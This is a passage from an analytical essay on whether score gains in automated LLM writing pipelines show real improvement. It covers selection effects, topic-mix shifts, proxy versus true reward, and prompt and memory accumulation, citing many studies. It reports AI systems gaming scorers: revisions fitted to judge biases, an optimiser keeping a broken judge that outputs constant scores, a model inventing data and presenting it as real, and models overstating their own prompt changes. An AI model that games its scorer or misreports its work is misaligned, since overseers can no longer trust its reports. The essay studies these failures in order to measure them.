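There is some evidence that LLM revision works like this. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared human and LLM revisers and found that LLMs pull a text or answer towards what they would typically have produced. This helps when the original is weaker than the model's usual output and hurts when it is as good or better. On a task based on IMDb film ratings, LLMs almost always made other LLMs' predictions worse but mostly improved those of humans, whose first attempts were less accurate. A pipeline that revises only low-scoring drafts applies revision where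 this pull is most likely to help, so its success doesn't show that the model can diagnose what is wrong with a draft.

Regression to the mean may also explain part of a result in *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review by LLMs. After revision based on the reviews, the average score of 22 rejected papers by LLMs rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of 35 rejected papers by humans rose from 5.66 to 6.02. Both rises were statistically significant, but a significance test can't distinguish better papers from regression to the mean, which also raises the average of a low-scoring group. Separating the two requires scoring some of the rejected papers again without revising them and subtracting their rise from that of the revised papers.

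### Deleted pieces and missing scores

Selection can also happen after publication. Suppose the pipeline deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its archive. If the archive averaged 70 with an SD of 8, the remaining pieces average 72.8, and a dashboard of the site's current average will show a rise of 2.8 points. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that remain.

Deletion has the opposite effect on a comparison between phases. If the operator calculates the early average from the pieces still online, the early phase looks better than it was, so a real gain may seem smaller. Keeping the scores of deleted pieces avoids both problems.

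Failed runs can distort the average in a similar way. Imagine that 10 out of 100 runs crash before producing an article and the other 90 articles average 72. If the log records each crash as zero, the average is 64.8. If a later version of the program leaves those scores blank, the average rises by 7.2 points to 72 only because crashes are recorded differently. Fixing the crashes would produce the same rise and improve the program, but it wouldn't make the articles better written.

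Leaving scores blank would be harmless if they were missing at random. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which used several models to grade an AI dental-hygiene coach, the missing scores clustered in particular judges and criteria, and for one Gemma model in longer prompts. In a more extreme case from Zhu, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no usable verdict on 30 of 210 answers. All 30 were answers to three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions had no usable verdicts at all. If a pipeline's scorer fails mainly on long articles and the pipeline starts writing more of them, the average will cover a shrinking, unrepresentative share of its work.

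Excluding results can also hide improvement. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested models that rewrite the software around them. Leaving out seven series with incomplete runs reduced the measured gain to 1.02 points, because scores had risen in all seven.

Benchmarks set a rule for failed runs in advance. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, counts crashed runs as failures. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several tasks at once, repeats a run only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score. It never repeats a run because of a low score, and it never picks the best of several valid attempts. A pipeline could use either approach, as long as it uses the same one in both phases.

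### A shift towards easier topics

The average can rise even if the pipeline publishes every draft and the scorer never fails. Suppose tutorials average 72 and news items average 62 throughout. In the early phase, 40% of the pieces are tutorials and 60% are news, and in the late phase the split is 70/30:

early: 0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 62 = 66

late: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 62 = 69

The overall mean rises by 3 points although neither tutorials nor news items have improved. This is a mix effect, a change in the average caused by a change in the share of easy and hard topics or formats. It can outweigh a decline. If both kinds of piece scored 2 points lower, the late average would be 67, still a point higher than the early one.

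A pipeline can shift its own mix without being instructed to, for example through a gate. If scores within each topic have an SD of 6, a gate at 67 passes about 80% of the tutorials and 20% of the news items. Tutorials then rise from 40% of drafts to 72% of published pieces.

Filtering can also happen before any writing. The contributor to Search Engine Land uses an agent to assess each proposed angle, so that weak ones never reach the writing stage. A similar filter in an unattended pipeline could raise the average score by steering the pipeline away from difficult subjects. That may be sensible editorial policy, but it doesn't make the pipeline better at handling a given brief.

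Part of the rise from 67 to 78 on Toolbrain.net could come from a change in the mix of posts. According to the *Build Log*, the site published 15 categories of post. Build logs and detailed guides with code blocks tended to score above 80, while quick news items without code often scored in the fifties. If the site published fewer news items after 12 May than before, that alone would have raised the average.

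Comparing tutorials with tutorials and news with news works as a check only if the categories are narrow enough, because a pipeline could still move from hard tutorials to easy ones.

### New rules that did not get better

A pipeline can also select among its own instructions. *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied an LLM agent that tried to improve searches for Chinese court cases. The agent wrote rules for rewriting search queries, for example by adding synonyms for legal terms. At each of up to 500 steps, it could write a new rule, test a combination of rules or remove a rule. A separate model with fixed weights then rewrote the queries, and a keyword search engine looked for matching cases. The score was recall, the percentage of relevant cases the search found.

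Tao and colleagues divided the 500 steps into five phases of 100 and compared the rules written in each phase by the best-performing agent, based on gpt-oss-120b, and the weakest, based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For both agents, the recall of new rules fluctuated without rising steadily, and every phase produced both good and bad rules. After hundreds of experiments with feedback, neither agent had become reliably better at writing rules.

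The search system still improved. The agent ran its experiments on 100 queries, and Tao and colleagues tested its best combination of rules on 700 others. With gpt-oss-120b, average recall on the new queries was 61.55%, compared with 58.69% without rewriting. A simpler method, which used the three best individual rules from batches written without feedback, reached 60.94%. The agent's small advantage over that method probably came from testing combinations and keeping the best, since the new rules weren't improving.

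It is harder to tell what elimination contributed. The retained rules had a higher median and maximum recall than the eliminated ones. Discarding weak rules could therefore raise the average recall of the active rules, and anyone who tracked only those could mistake the rise for the agent learning to write better rules.

Elimination may still have helped by making the search manageable. The gpt-oss-120b agent finished with 5.8 rules on average, and six rules allow only 63 combinations. Despite instructions to aim for about six rules, the Qwen agent finished with 37.8 on average, and 38 rules allow about 275 billion combinations. But the gpt-oss-120b agent sometimes eliminated rules almost as good as the best it kept.

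Tao and colleagues did not run the same agent with elimination switched off, so the effect of elimination remains unknown. Comparing the two agents can't isolate that effect, because gpt-oss-120b was also better at building on its earlier successes. The Qwen agent still slightly beat the simpler method on average recall (60.29% to 59.95%), which suggests that strict elimination isn't necessary for a gain.

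Unlike a good draft, which improves one article, a good rule stays in the system and can help with later queries, as the test on 700 new queries showed. Selecting rules can therefore amount to self-improvement even if the agent never gets better at proposing them.

### Whether selection helps readers

An operator might object that none of this matters to readers, who see only what the pipeline publishes. If a gate keeps bad articles off the site, readers are better off, whether or not the writer has improved.

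Publishing only the drafts that pass a scorer can reduce the share of articles with serious errors. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a serious error, and the scorer passes 90% of sound drafts but only 50% of flawed ones. Of every 100 drafts, 72 sound and 10 flawed ones pass, so the share of published articles with a serious error falls to 12%. Retrying until a draft passes takes about 1.2 drafts per article and leaves that share at 12%. If the scorer passed sound and flawed drafts at the same rate, the share would stay at 20%. Zhu's judge credited answers with points they didn't contain 10.4% of the time and missed points they did contain 0.1% of the time, so a gate based on its scores would let through some answers that should fail.

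Landesberg measured how much readers might gain from best-of-4. In the main test, GPT-5 picked the response it scored highest. Measured against reference scores, its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the possible pairs. On a smaller set of prompts, five other judges achieved between 18.6% and 69.4%, with GPT-5.2 the best. In a pilot where all four responces came from the same model, as they would in most pipelines, the figure was 2.2%, but this is a very rough estimate because the pilot had only 24 prompts. Selection can therefore help readers a good deal or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the recorded rise.

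Where selection does help, it supports the claim that the published articles got better, but not that the pipeline learned to write better. To check for such learning, an operator needs the scores of all first drafts, including the rejected ones. If their average stays flat on comparable briefs while the published average rises, selection is the likelier explanation.

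## When revision fits the scorer

Suppose the scorer has stayed the same, the late briefs resemble the early ones, and the log includes every piece. If the average score still rises, the texts have changed in ways that raise their scores. Much of that change happens in revision, and a revised draft can score higher without being better.

An article might score 68 and receive a critique that its main claim has no source and that it lacks depth. The writing model might repair a real fault by finding a source. It might use the extra time to recheck the article's figures, which it could have done without a critique. Or it might add four paragraphs of background that no reader needs, because the scorer tends to rate longer articles as deeper. Any of these changes could raise the score to 75, and the log would look the same. Adding the background is an example of score fitting, a change that raises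 the in-loop score by fitting the scorer's biases, without a comparable gain in quality.

### Proxy and true reward

Wahi's framework distinguishes the true reward, R, which measures how well a piece does its job, from the proxy reward, R̂, which is the score the pipeline optimises instead. Their averages over everything the pipeline writes are J and Ĵ, and the log contains only Ĵ. When Ĵ rises while J falls, the pipeline has overoptimised the proxy. Ĵ can also rise while J stays flat, which does readers no harm but makes the log misleading. Nobody can observe R directly, so studies substitute human ratings or unit tests, which have errors of their own.

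A constant scoring error, such as R̂ = R + 10, does no damage. It leaves the pieces in the same order, so pursuing a higher score still improves quality. Errors do damage only if they differ between pieces and the pipeline can produce more of the pieces the scorer overrates.

Wahi works through an example with five possible outputs, which here stand for five kinds of draft. Two scorers make different mistakes about them.

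| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Suppose the pipeline uses best-of-n selection, and scorer A makes its serious mistakes on drafts of kinds 4 and 5, which are rare. With one draft per brief, the average true reward is 0.31. Picking the highest-scoring of eight drafts raises it to 0.68, so moderate selection helps. With 64 drafts, at least one is usually of a rare kind and is selected. The average score rises from 0.78 to 0.93, but the average true reward drops to 0.35.

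Scorer B overrates kind 1, which makes up half of all drafts, so choosing drafts by score does harm from the start. The best of eight drafts scores 0.90 on average, up from 0.75 for a single draft, but its true reward is close to zero. Wahi invented the numbers, so they don't show how often real scorers behave like A or B. But A's pattern is a reason not to trust a short trial, because an operator could confirm with human readers that a little optimisation helps and then run the pipeline well past the point where it stops helping.

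*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested both rewards on school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. A Qwen3 model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and training then adjusted its weights to favour the answers it had accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded matching the known solution instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

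The experiment was designed to keep accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got most problems right, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was 9 to 13 points instead of 74. Few pipelines train their own models, and articles are rarely just right or wrong, but a scorer still has fewer mistakes to miss when the writer makes few.

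### Habits that a scorer can reward

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites earlier findings that LLM judges favour longer and more agreeable answers. Judges can also favour surface polish. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on months of running automated loops, describes judges that gave too much credit to code with tidy structure, conventional names and helpful comments. They gave too little weight to faults that can be found only by working out what the code will do.

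Scorers can also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on clinical notes written by AI. A checker that looked for individual facts caught 21 of 131 omissions, and 22 after an optimiser rewrote its prompt. If a content pipeline's scorer has the same weakness, the writing model can respond to criticism of a passage by deleting it, and the scorer may not detect the omission.

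A fixed bias in the scorer doesn't raise the average by itself, because it affects early and late pieces alike. The average rises only if the texts move towards what the scorer scores highly. Wahi reports such a move in a system that reviewed contracts. The system had to decide whether a clause broke a policy, mark the offending words and explain why. Code compared the first two answers with those of human reviewers, and an LLM judge decided whether the explanation meant the same as the reviewer's. One change to the system's prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%.

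Wahi's framework paper, which cites this case, attributes the rise to the new prompt's use of the judge's preferred vocabulary. It adds that precision, the share of reported defects that are real, did not change. The system had therefore become no more reliable when it flagged a clause. However, a system could explain the same decisions better, so unchanged precision alone can't prove that the explanations hadn't improved. The sample was probably also small. The policy test sets contain at most 19 cases each, and no set that small can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates must either cover different numbers of cases or combine several sets.

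In another, clearer example from Wahi, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One version replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for everything. Because the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, a constant 3 reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser kept that version.

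### Essays rated by people

An early experiment used human ratings to test whether revision improves essays as much as the model's scores suggest. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays five times each. The same model acted as author and judge, GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and suggested changes. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays on the same rubric. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

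GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five revisions, the model's scores rose far above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation, and on the other criteria they levelled off after one revision or fell towards the end. The loop therefore fixed some real faults, but GPT-3.5's scores greatly overstated the improvement.

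Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay alone, without the earlier dialogue. These scores stayed close to the human ones. If the revised essays had simply fit the model's preferences, it should have scored them too highly in a fresh session as well. The dialogue seems to have mattered more. When the author and judge had the same number of earlier rounds in context, the model's scores diverged clearly from the human ones, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one had more rounds in context than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

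A judge that reads the dialogue is a slightly different scorer in each round because its prompt keeps growing. An operator can easily check for this by having the same model score the first and last versions in separate sessions. If most of the gain disappears, that part came from the dialogue and not from the text.

GPT-4 also scored the revised essays higher than people did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the two sets of scores did not move in opposite directions. Both models date from 2023, and the size of the effect may be different with current ones. The risk from accumulated dialogue still applies to the loops people build. In Wahi's system, the model that rewrites prompts keeps a record of a reviewer's objections while it retries, and Wahi warns that this can make it converge on the reviewer instead of the task.

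### Six rounds without a shared dialogue

Zhang and Yang tested revision with judges that started afresh each time. A model from a third family revised 40 research proposals over six rounds in response to a judge's critiques. Zhang and Yang then had the final versions rescored with new random seeds, so that lucky scores during the loop wouldn't count. The proposals gained 0.30 SD (95% interval 0.10 to 0.53).

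To test how much of this depended on the judge, Zhang and Yang also gave 20 of the proposals a generic revision without the judge's critiques. A judge from another family scored both versions. The versions revised with critiques scored only 0.06 SD higher, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.30. Zhang and Yang report detecting no moderate-to-large effect specific to the original judge. Their data exclude effects of 0.26 SD or more, but effects of 0.10 to 0.25 SD remain possible.

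This is an indirect test of score fitting, because a change that fitted only the in-loop judge wouldn't raise another judge's score. It shows most directly that the critiques added little to the other judge's scores. Zhang and Yang also looked at the proposals on which the old and new versions of a judge disagreed most. If the revisions had exploited one version's quirks, the gains on those proposals should have carried over least. They found no clear link between disagreement and how well gains carried over, although 40 proposals are too few to rule out a moderate one.

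Stopping such a test early can mislead operators. After nine proposals, the comparison with generic revision looked significant, but the effect disappeared in the full sample.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens over months. In a log with an SD of 8 points, an effect of 0.25 SD would add 2 points. Zhang and Yang caution that their limits don't cover small effects that accumulate over repeated generations of a pipeline, or loops in which the author and judge share a dialogue. Pan and colleagues used different models and texts, so the shared dialogue may not fully explain their larger effect.

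### A story loop without a control run

In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, Valdivia and Burelli (2026) studied a loop closer to a content pipeline. Their system writes stories for children aged three to six, who choose elements such as a cat, a kitchen and a black dress by placing tiles on a board. In a simulation without children, a small Gemma 2 model wrote the stories. Five editor models critiqued the stories and scored how well they used the chosen elements. After the first story, each editor scored only the versions the writer produced in response to its own critiques.

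The average score rose in every round with every editor, from 65–79% in the first round to 86–91% in the fifth. The largest rise came in the second round, when the writer first had a critique to work from. Valdivia and Burelli attribute it to the critique and the fuller prompt.

However, the editor's prompt changed in the same round. It now included the initial story, the earlier critique, and the question "Is the new story an improvement over the previous one?" An editor given its own critique and a story written to address it may raise the score even if the story is no better. Valdivia and Burelli could have tested this by having the editors score the later stories with the original prompt.

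They also report no run in which the writer revised without critiques, which would have shown what extra attempts achieve alone. Nor did they test how far the gains carried over by having each editor score the stories revised for the other four. They acknowledge that the scores measure only the quality the editor perceives. Two professional story writers and a designer of the game reviewed the stories informally and thought that revision improved coherence and the use of the chosen elements. The stories may well have improved, but the scores can't show by how much.

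### Forty-nine pairs of writers and graders

Scores rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds in Rohan Alexander's *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, which includes several comparisons that the story study lacks. Seven models each acted as writer and grader, which gave 49 pairs, and Alexander ran every pair three times. The writer collected data, analysed them and wrote a short paper. A program ran the code, and the grader marked the project on 26 rubric items. The writer then had two chances to revise, using the marks, the comments and a record of any code that had failed.

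Alexander also had the writers revise the same first submissions twice without this feedback, but with the same additional time and number of tool calls. In another test, the writers had the full allowance for all three rounds in one session and submitted once. The table gives the average percentage from the six graders other than the writer.

| Writer | First submission | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback | One long session |
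|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| All writers | 58 | 65 | 73 | 63 |

Nearly half of the 15-point rise, from 58% to 73%, occurred without feedback. Much of the rest came from Haiku 4.5, which often made up data and presented them as real. This serious fault scores zero under the rubric, and Haiku rarely corrected it until a grader pointed it out. Excluding Haiku, the average rose from about 67% to 74% without feedback and to 78% with it, so additional work alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

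In one long session, four of the seven writers scored within three points of their result with feedback, or slightly above it. Gemini and Haiku did much worse that way and pulled the average down to 63%. Both stopped after using about half of their tool calls, whereas separate rounds made them start work again. These results are less certain than the others because each writer had only three long sessions.

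The grading was not entirely independent of the loop, because in six of the seven runs one of the six graders had also supplied the feedback. But that grader would have had to overrate the revised projects by an average of 56 points to produce the whole 8-point advantage of feedback, so its habits alone can't explain much of the advantage. Habits that the graders share are harder to rule out, and no human graded the projects. The writers also had the rubric from the start, and Alexander acknowledges that they may have targeted it without improving the underlying work.

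On average, models scored their own final submissions about 9 points higher than the other six graders did. Haiku (37 points higher) and Gemini (23 higher) account for almost all of that gap. Both also graded other writers leniently, so the gap could reflect general leniency rather than a preference for their own style. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which graded everyone strictly, scored their own work 7 and 3 points lower than the other graders did. A test for self-preference would have to check whether a model scores its own work above other writers' work by a wider margin than the other graders do.

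Small changes in an individual project's score were often uninformative. When the same grader scored a final submission three times, the scores differed by almost 4 points on average. In the third round, 51% of the changes in score were smaller than the grader's own variation. Errors in both directions largely cancel over 147 runs, so this does not mean that half of the average rise was noise. But an operator who sees one article go from 84 to 86 has little reason to think it improved.

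Revision also broke projects. In 26 of 294 revisions, code or a paper that had worked stopped working, usually because the writer ran out of time or tool calls. In one run, Haiku gave Gemini's paper 99% with a single comment about the discussion section. Gemini damaged the paper's formatting while rewriting that section and couldn't repair it, and the score fell to 89%. The grader could detect this kind of damage because a program had run the project and reported the failure.

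The papers grew longer as their scores rose, from a median of about 3,600 words to 3,900 and then 4,300. Alexander didn't test whether length itself raised scores. The extra text could be padding, but it could also be real repairs that added material the rubric required.

Alexander tested whether high scores meant that a project was right by making seven copies of one final submission, each with a different fault. Every model graded each copy three times. The original averaged 95%. The copy with invented data averaged 14%, because six graders gave it zero and Haiku gave it 100%. No other fault lowered the average by more than 5 points. A false headline result reduced it to 92%, and a causal claim based only on an association reduced it to 93%.

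Under the same rubric, an optional extra such as a datasheet (a document describing the data) can earn up to 4 of the 108 marks, or 3.7 percentage points. A revision that added a datasheet but got the main finding wrong could therefore score slightly higher than the version it replaced.

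## When prompts and memory accumulate

A lesson stored from revising one piece changes every later piece. For example, if four extra paragraphs of background raise an article's score, the pipeline may save a note that articles need at least that much background. The note goes into the prompt for every later article, so first drafts include the extra paragraphs and score higher before any revision.

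Prompt accumulation is the growth or rewriting of the instructions, examples and memory that a pipeline carries from one piece to the next. A pipeline can learn this way, but it can also make score fitting permanent, as the new prompt in Wahi's contract reviewer did. A saved note can raise the scores of first drafts, which a new gate does not do, and a pipeline that saves one every week could produce a gradual rise that looks like a learning curve.

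### What a stored lesson can do

Some lessons are clearly useful. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that succeeded in one of eight attempts to create a project on GitLab, a site for managing software, and add two members. The project page's link for inviting team members leads to documentation instead of the membership settings. The agent kept missing this fact about the site until the memory system, also called Hippo, compared the attempts and stored a note about it. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks, compared with none of eight without memory. A content pipeline might similarly learn that its publishing software breaks wide tables.

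Other notes are redundant. If a model already writes clearly, telling it to be clear makes the prompt longer and changes little. Notes can also conflict, such as when one requires short introductions and another requires a detailed opening story.

A correct note can go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required knowledge from earlier ones. Agents succeeded 3–10% of the time without that knowledge and 97–100% of the time with valid experience. When the experience came from an outdated version of the task's setting, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten. Outdated experience was still better than none, but agents did worse with more of it.

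Changing the model can also make a note less useful. In *REM* (2026), the same stored material helped mid-level coding agents but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points, although the comparison used only one run per model. Notes that made up for an old writing model's weaknesses could make its replacement perform worse.

An overrated article can also mislead a content pipeline that learns from its scorer. Something similar happened in the Hippo experiments, where agents sometimes answered "none" after an incomplete search and happened to be right. A memory that relied on success alone stored these attempts as good examples, and the agents repeated the mistake. Hippo therefore also uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning was sound. Replacing that judge with plain success labels lowered success by 1.8% to 8.5% across five websites.

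### Six models rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied prompt accumulation without an outside score. Six models started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Each model could draft a new prompt, try it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopt it as the next version or declare that no further change was needed. Stroganov asked the models to improve themselves in some runs, asked them to make themselves happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. Each combination of model and instruction was run three times, for a total of 54 runs. Most runs were capped at 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run reach 101.

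When asked to improve themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to stop after one or two versions in every run. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Opus rejected 72% of its own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 4%.

GPT-5.1's improvement prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 over 20 versions. Grok-4 kept adding items to a list of values. In one version it added only "health literacy" and called this "a genuine step forward". In the long GPT-4o run, the prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words while its vocabulary kept changing. Between versions 49 and 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and called the result a "remarkable evolution". Its explanations alone would suggest that the prompt had improved a hundred times in a row.

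Stroganov checked whether such changes improved the models' answers. For each sampled change, the same model answered one of its earlier test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. A judge compared the two answers twice, without knowing which was which and with the order reversed the second time. A win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The audit made 76 comparisons across five models and left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available.

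The table shows the first change separately because it replaces an empty prompt. Each cell gives the number of wins for the new prompt, wins for the old prompt, and comparisons without a consistent verdict.

| Model | First prompt against none | Later changes | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
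| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Opus did best, but five of its seven wins came from writing a first prompt. Only four comparisons tested its later changes, too few to show whether it could keep improving. GPT-5.1's old prompts beat its new ones 8 to 3, and the judge often preferred the old prompts' shorter, more concrete answers. For GPT-4o, the judge never showed a consistent preference for either the old or the new prompts.

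The model that wrote the prompts and the answers also judged the answers, which matters most for GPT-4o. A judge that tends to favour whichever answer comes first will reverse its verdict when the order changes, even if one answer is better. The 20 inconsistent verdicts therefore show that GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell the answers apart, but a different judge or a person might have. Stroganov repeated the judging without the old prompt and got a similar pattern, but again used the same model as the judge.

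The samples are also small. If GPT-5.1's old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would still occur about 23% of the time. Stroganov limited answers to 800 tokens (the word fragments that models process). If that cut off some long answers, it would have put the wordier prompts at a disadvantage.

The audit compared only neighbouring versions, so it could have missed gains that are too small to detect in one step but add up over a hundred. Comparing the first GPT-4o prompt with the last would test this, but Stroganov leaves comparisons of early and late prompts on standard benchmarks to future work. For now, the audit supports the claim that models misjudge their own changes more strongly than the claim that those changes never help. None of the 631 notes and decisions from the improvement runs mentions that an apparent gain might be due to chance.

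### Gains on new tasks

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that memory can help. Its method, ACE, stores lessons as a list of separate entries, each with counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. The model attempts a task in one call, works out what went right or wrong in a second, and writes new entries in a third. A program then adds these to the list and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole list.

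The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where agents complete tasks by writing code. They used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three roles, so no knowledge could come from a stronger model. The agent built its list on training tasks, then attempted each task in a separate set once. Average success rose from 42.4% without the list to 59.4% with it. Success still rose to 57.2% when the agent built the list without access to correct answers.

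This nearly meets the definition of self-improvement, because the tasks were new, the model was fixed and the agent had written the lessons that helped it. The budget was not strictly equal, since the longer prompts required more computation. However, providers often charge less for text repeated from one call to the next. In a separate test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut the cost of ACE's input by 83%.

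AppWorld also gave the agent reliable feedback, because code either runs or fails. On a task of labelling items in financial reports, the agent updated its list as it worked without seeing correct answers, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. On a financial calculation task, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% under the same conditions. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older method, lowered accuracy on both tasks. Writing articles is probably closer to the labelling task, because a pipeline can't run an article to find out whether it works.

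A second group found that ACE can improve results on AppWorld, but that its gains depend on the model and the feedback. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 66% to 76% when ACE had correct answers, but was 65% when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 68% to 60% with correct answers and rose to 74% without them.

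Memory can also help more recent models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Hippo raised success from 64.2% to 72.9% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and from 81.5% to 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) built a memory from part of each benchmark and found that it improved results on the rest. A fairly small memory produced most of the gain.

### What the comparisons control for

A gain over the same agent without memory doesn't show that memory was the best use of the extra computation. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) addresses this by giving a plain agent up to 15 steps per task and agents with memory or skill modules 10. Total token use is roughly comparable because the modules use tokens too.

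Song and colleagues included a similar plain agent but allowed it 50 steps, while the others had 30. On WebArena, it beat two established memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, with all four models tested, though only by about a point with GPT-5.6 Sol. Hippo beat the plain agent with every model, so its gain is harder to attribute to extra steps.

Extra attempts are another possible explanation. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. The 73.6% isn't directly comparable with Hippo's 72.9%, which is an average per attempt. To benefit from eight attempts, an operator also needs a way to recognise a successful one. But Hippo makes eight attempts at each task it learns from, and Song and colleagues argue that any such method should have to beat plain retries.

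Deleting the memory shows whether it helps, but not why. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) studied agents whose only record of past tasks was a set of condensed lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four WebArena settings, but scrambling their meaning did not always. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever it contains. A content operator could test this by giving the writing model notes of the same length and format from an unrelated pipeline.

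Memory methods also tend to perform less well outside the papers that introduce them. *MemEvolve* (2025) tested seven existing methods on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Five scored below the same agent without memory, one matched it and one beat it by less than a point. The paper's own method beat the agent without memory by about four points. An operator has little reason to assume that a memory module will help before testing it on the pipeline's own briefs.

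### When memory starts to do harm

Even a useful memory can get worse as the pipeline updates it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated the lessons in its memory after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved them all.

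Part of the fall could be regression to the mean, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that GPT-5.4 got right. In a larger test that is less vulnerable to this, average accuracy over ten runs on 33 puzzles was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. GPT-5.4 had solved all 33 at least once without memory, but with the updated memory it solved only 20.

The lessons failed for several reasons. GPT-5.4 merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, and lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. When the puzzles were too similar, the lessons fitted those examples and failed on simple variations. A single bad entry can also do a lot of damage. On a simulated shopping site, a stored routine kept the agent clicking through pages of results instead of buying the item, and removing it raised the agent's success rate.

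Zhang, Lin and colleagues also varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory, and Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the success rates. A dash means the study's comparison didn't include that condition.

| How the memory changes | ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-5.4 | WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model may rewrite existing entries | 43.2% | 54.6% |
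| Model may only add entries | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Model may add and delete entries | 64.0% | 72.9% |
| Model adds entries without seeing old ones | 70.0% | – |
| Program keeps full records instead of lessons | 76.6% | – |
| No memory | – | 64.2% |

Rewriting did worst in both studies, and adding and deleting entries worked better than only adding them. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that repeated rewriting is risky. A rewritten entry replaces the old one, so any detail the model leaves out is unavailable for the next update.

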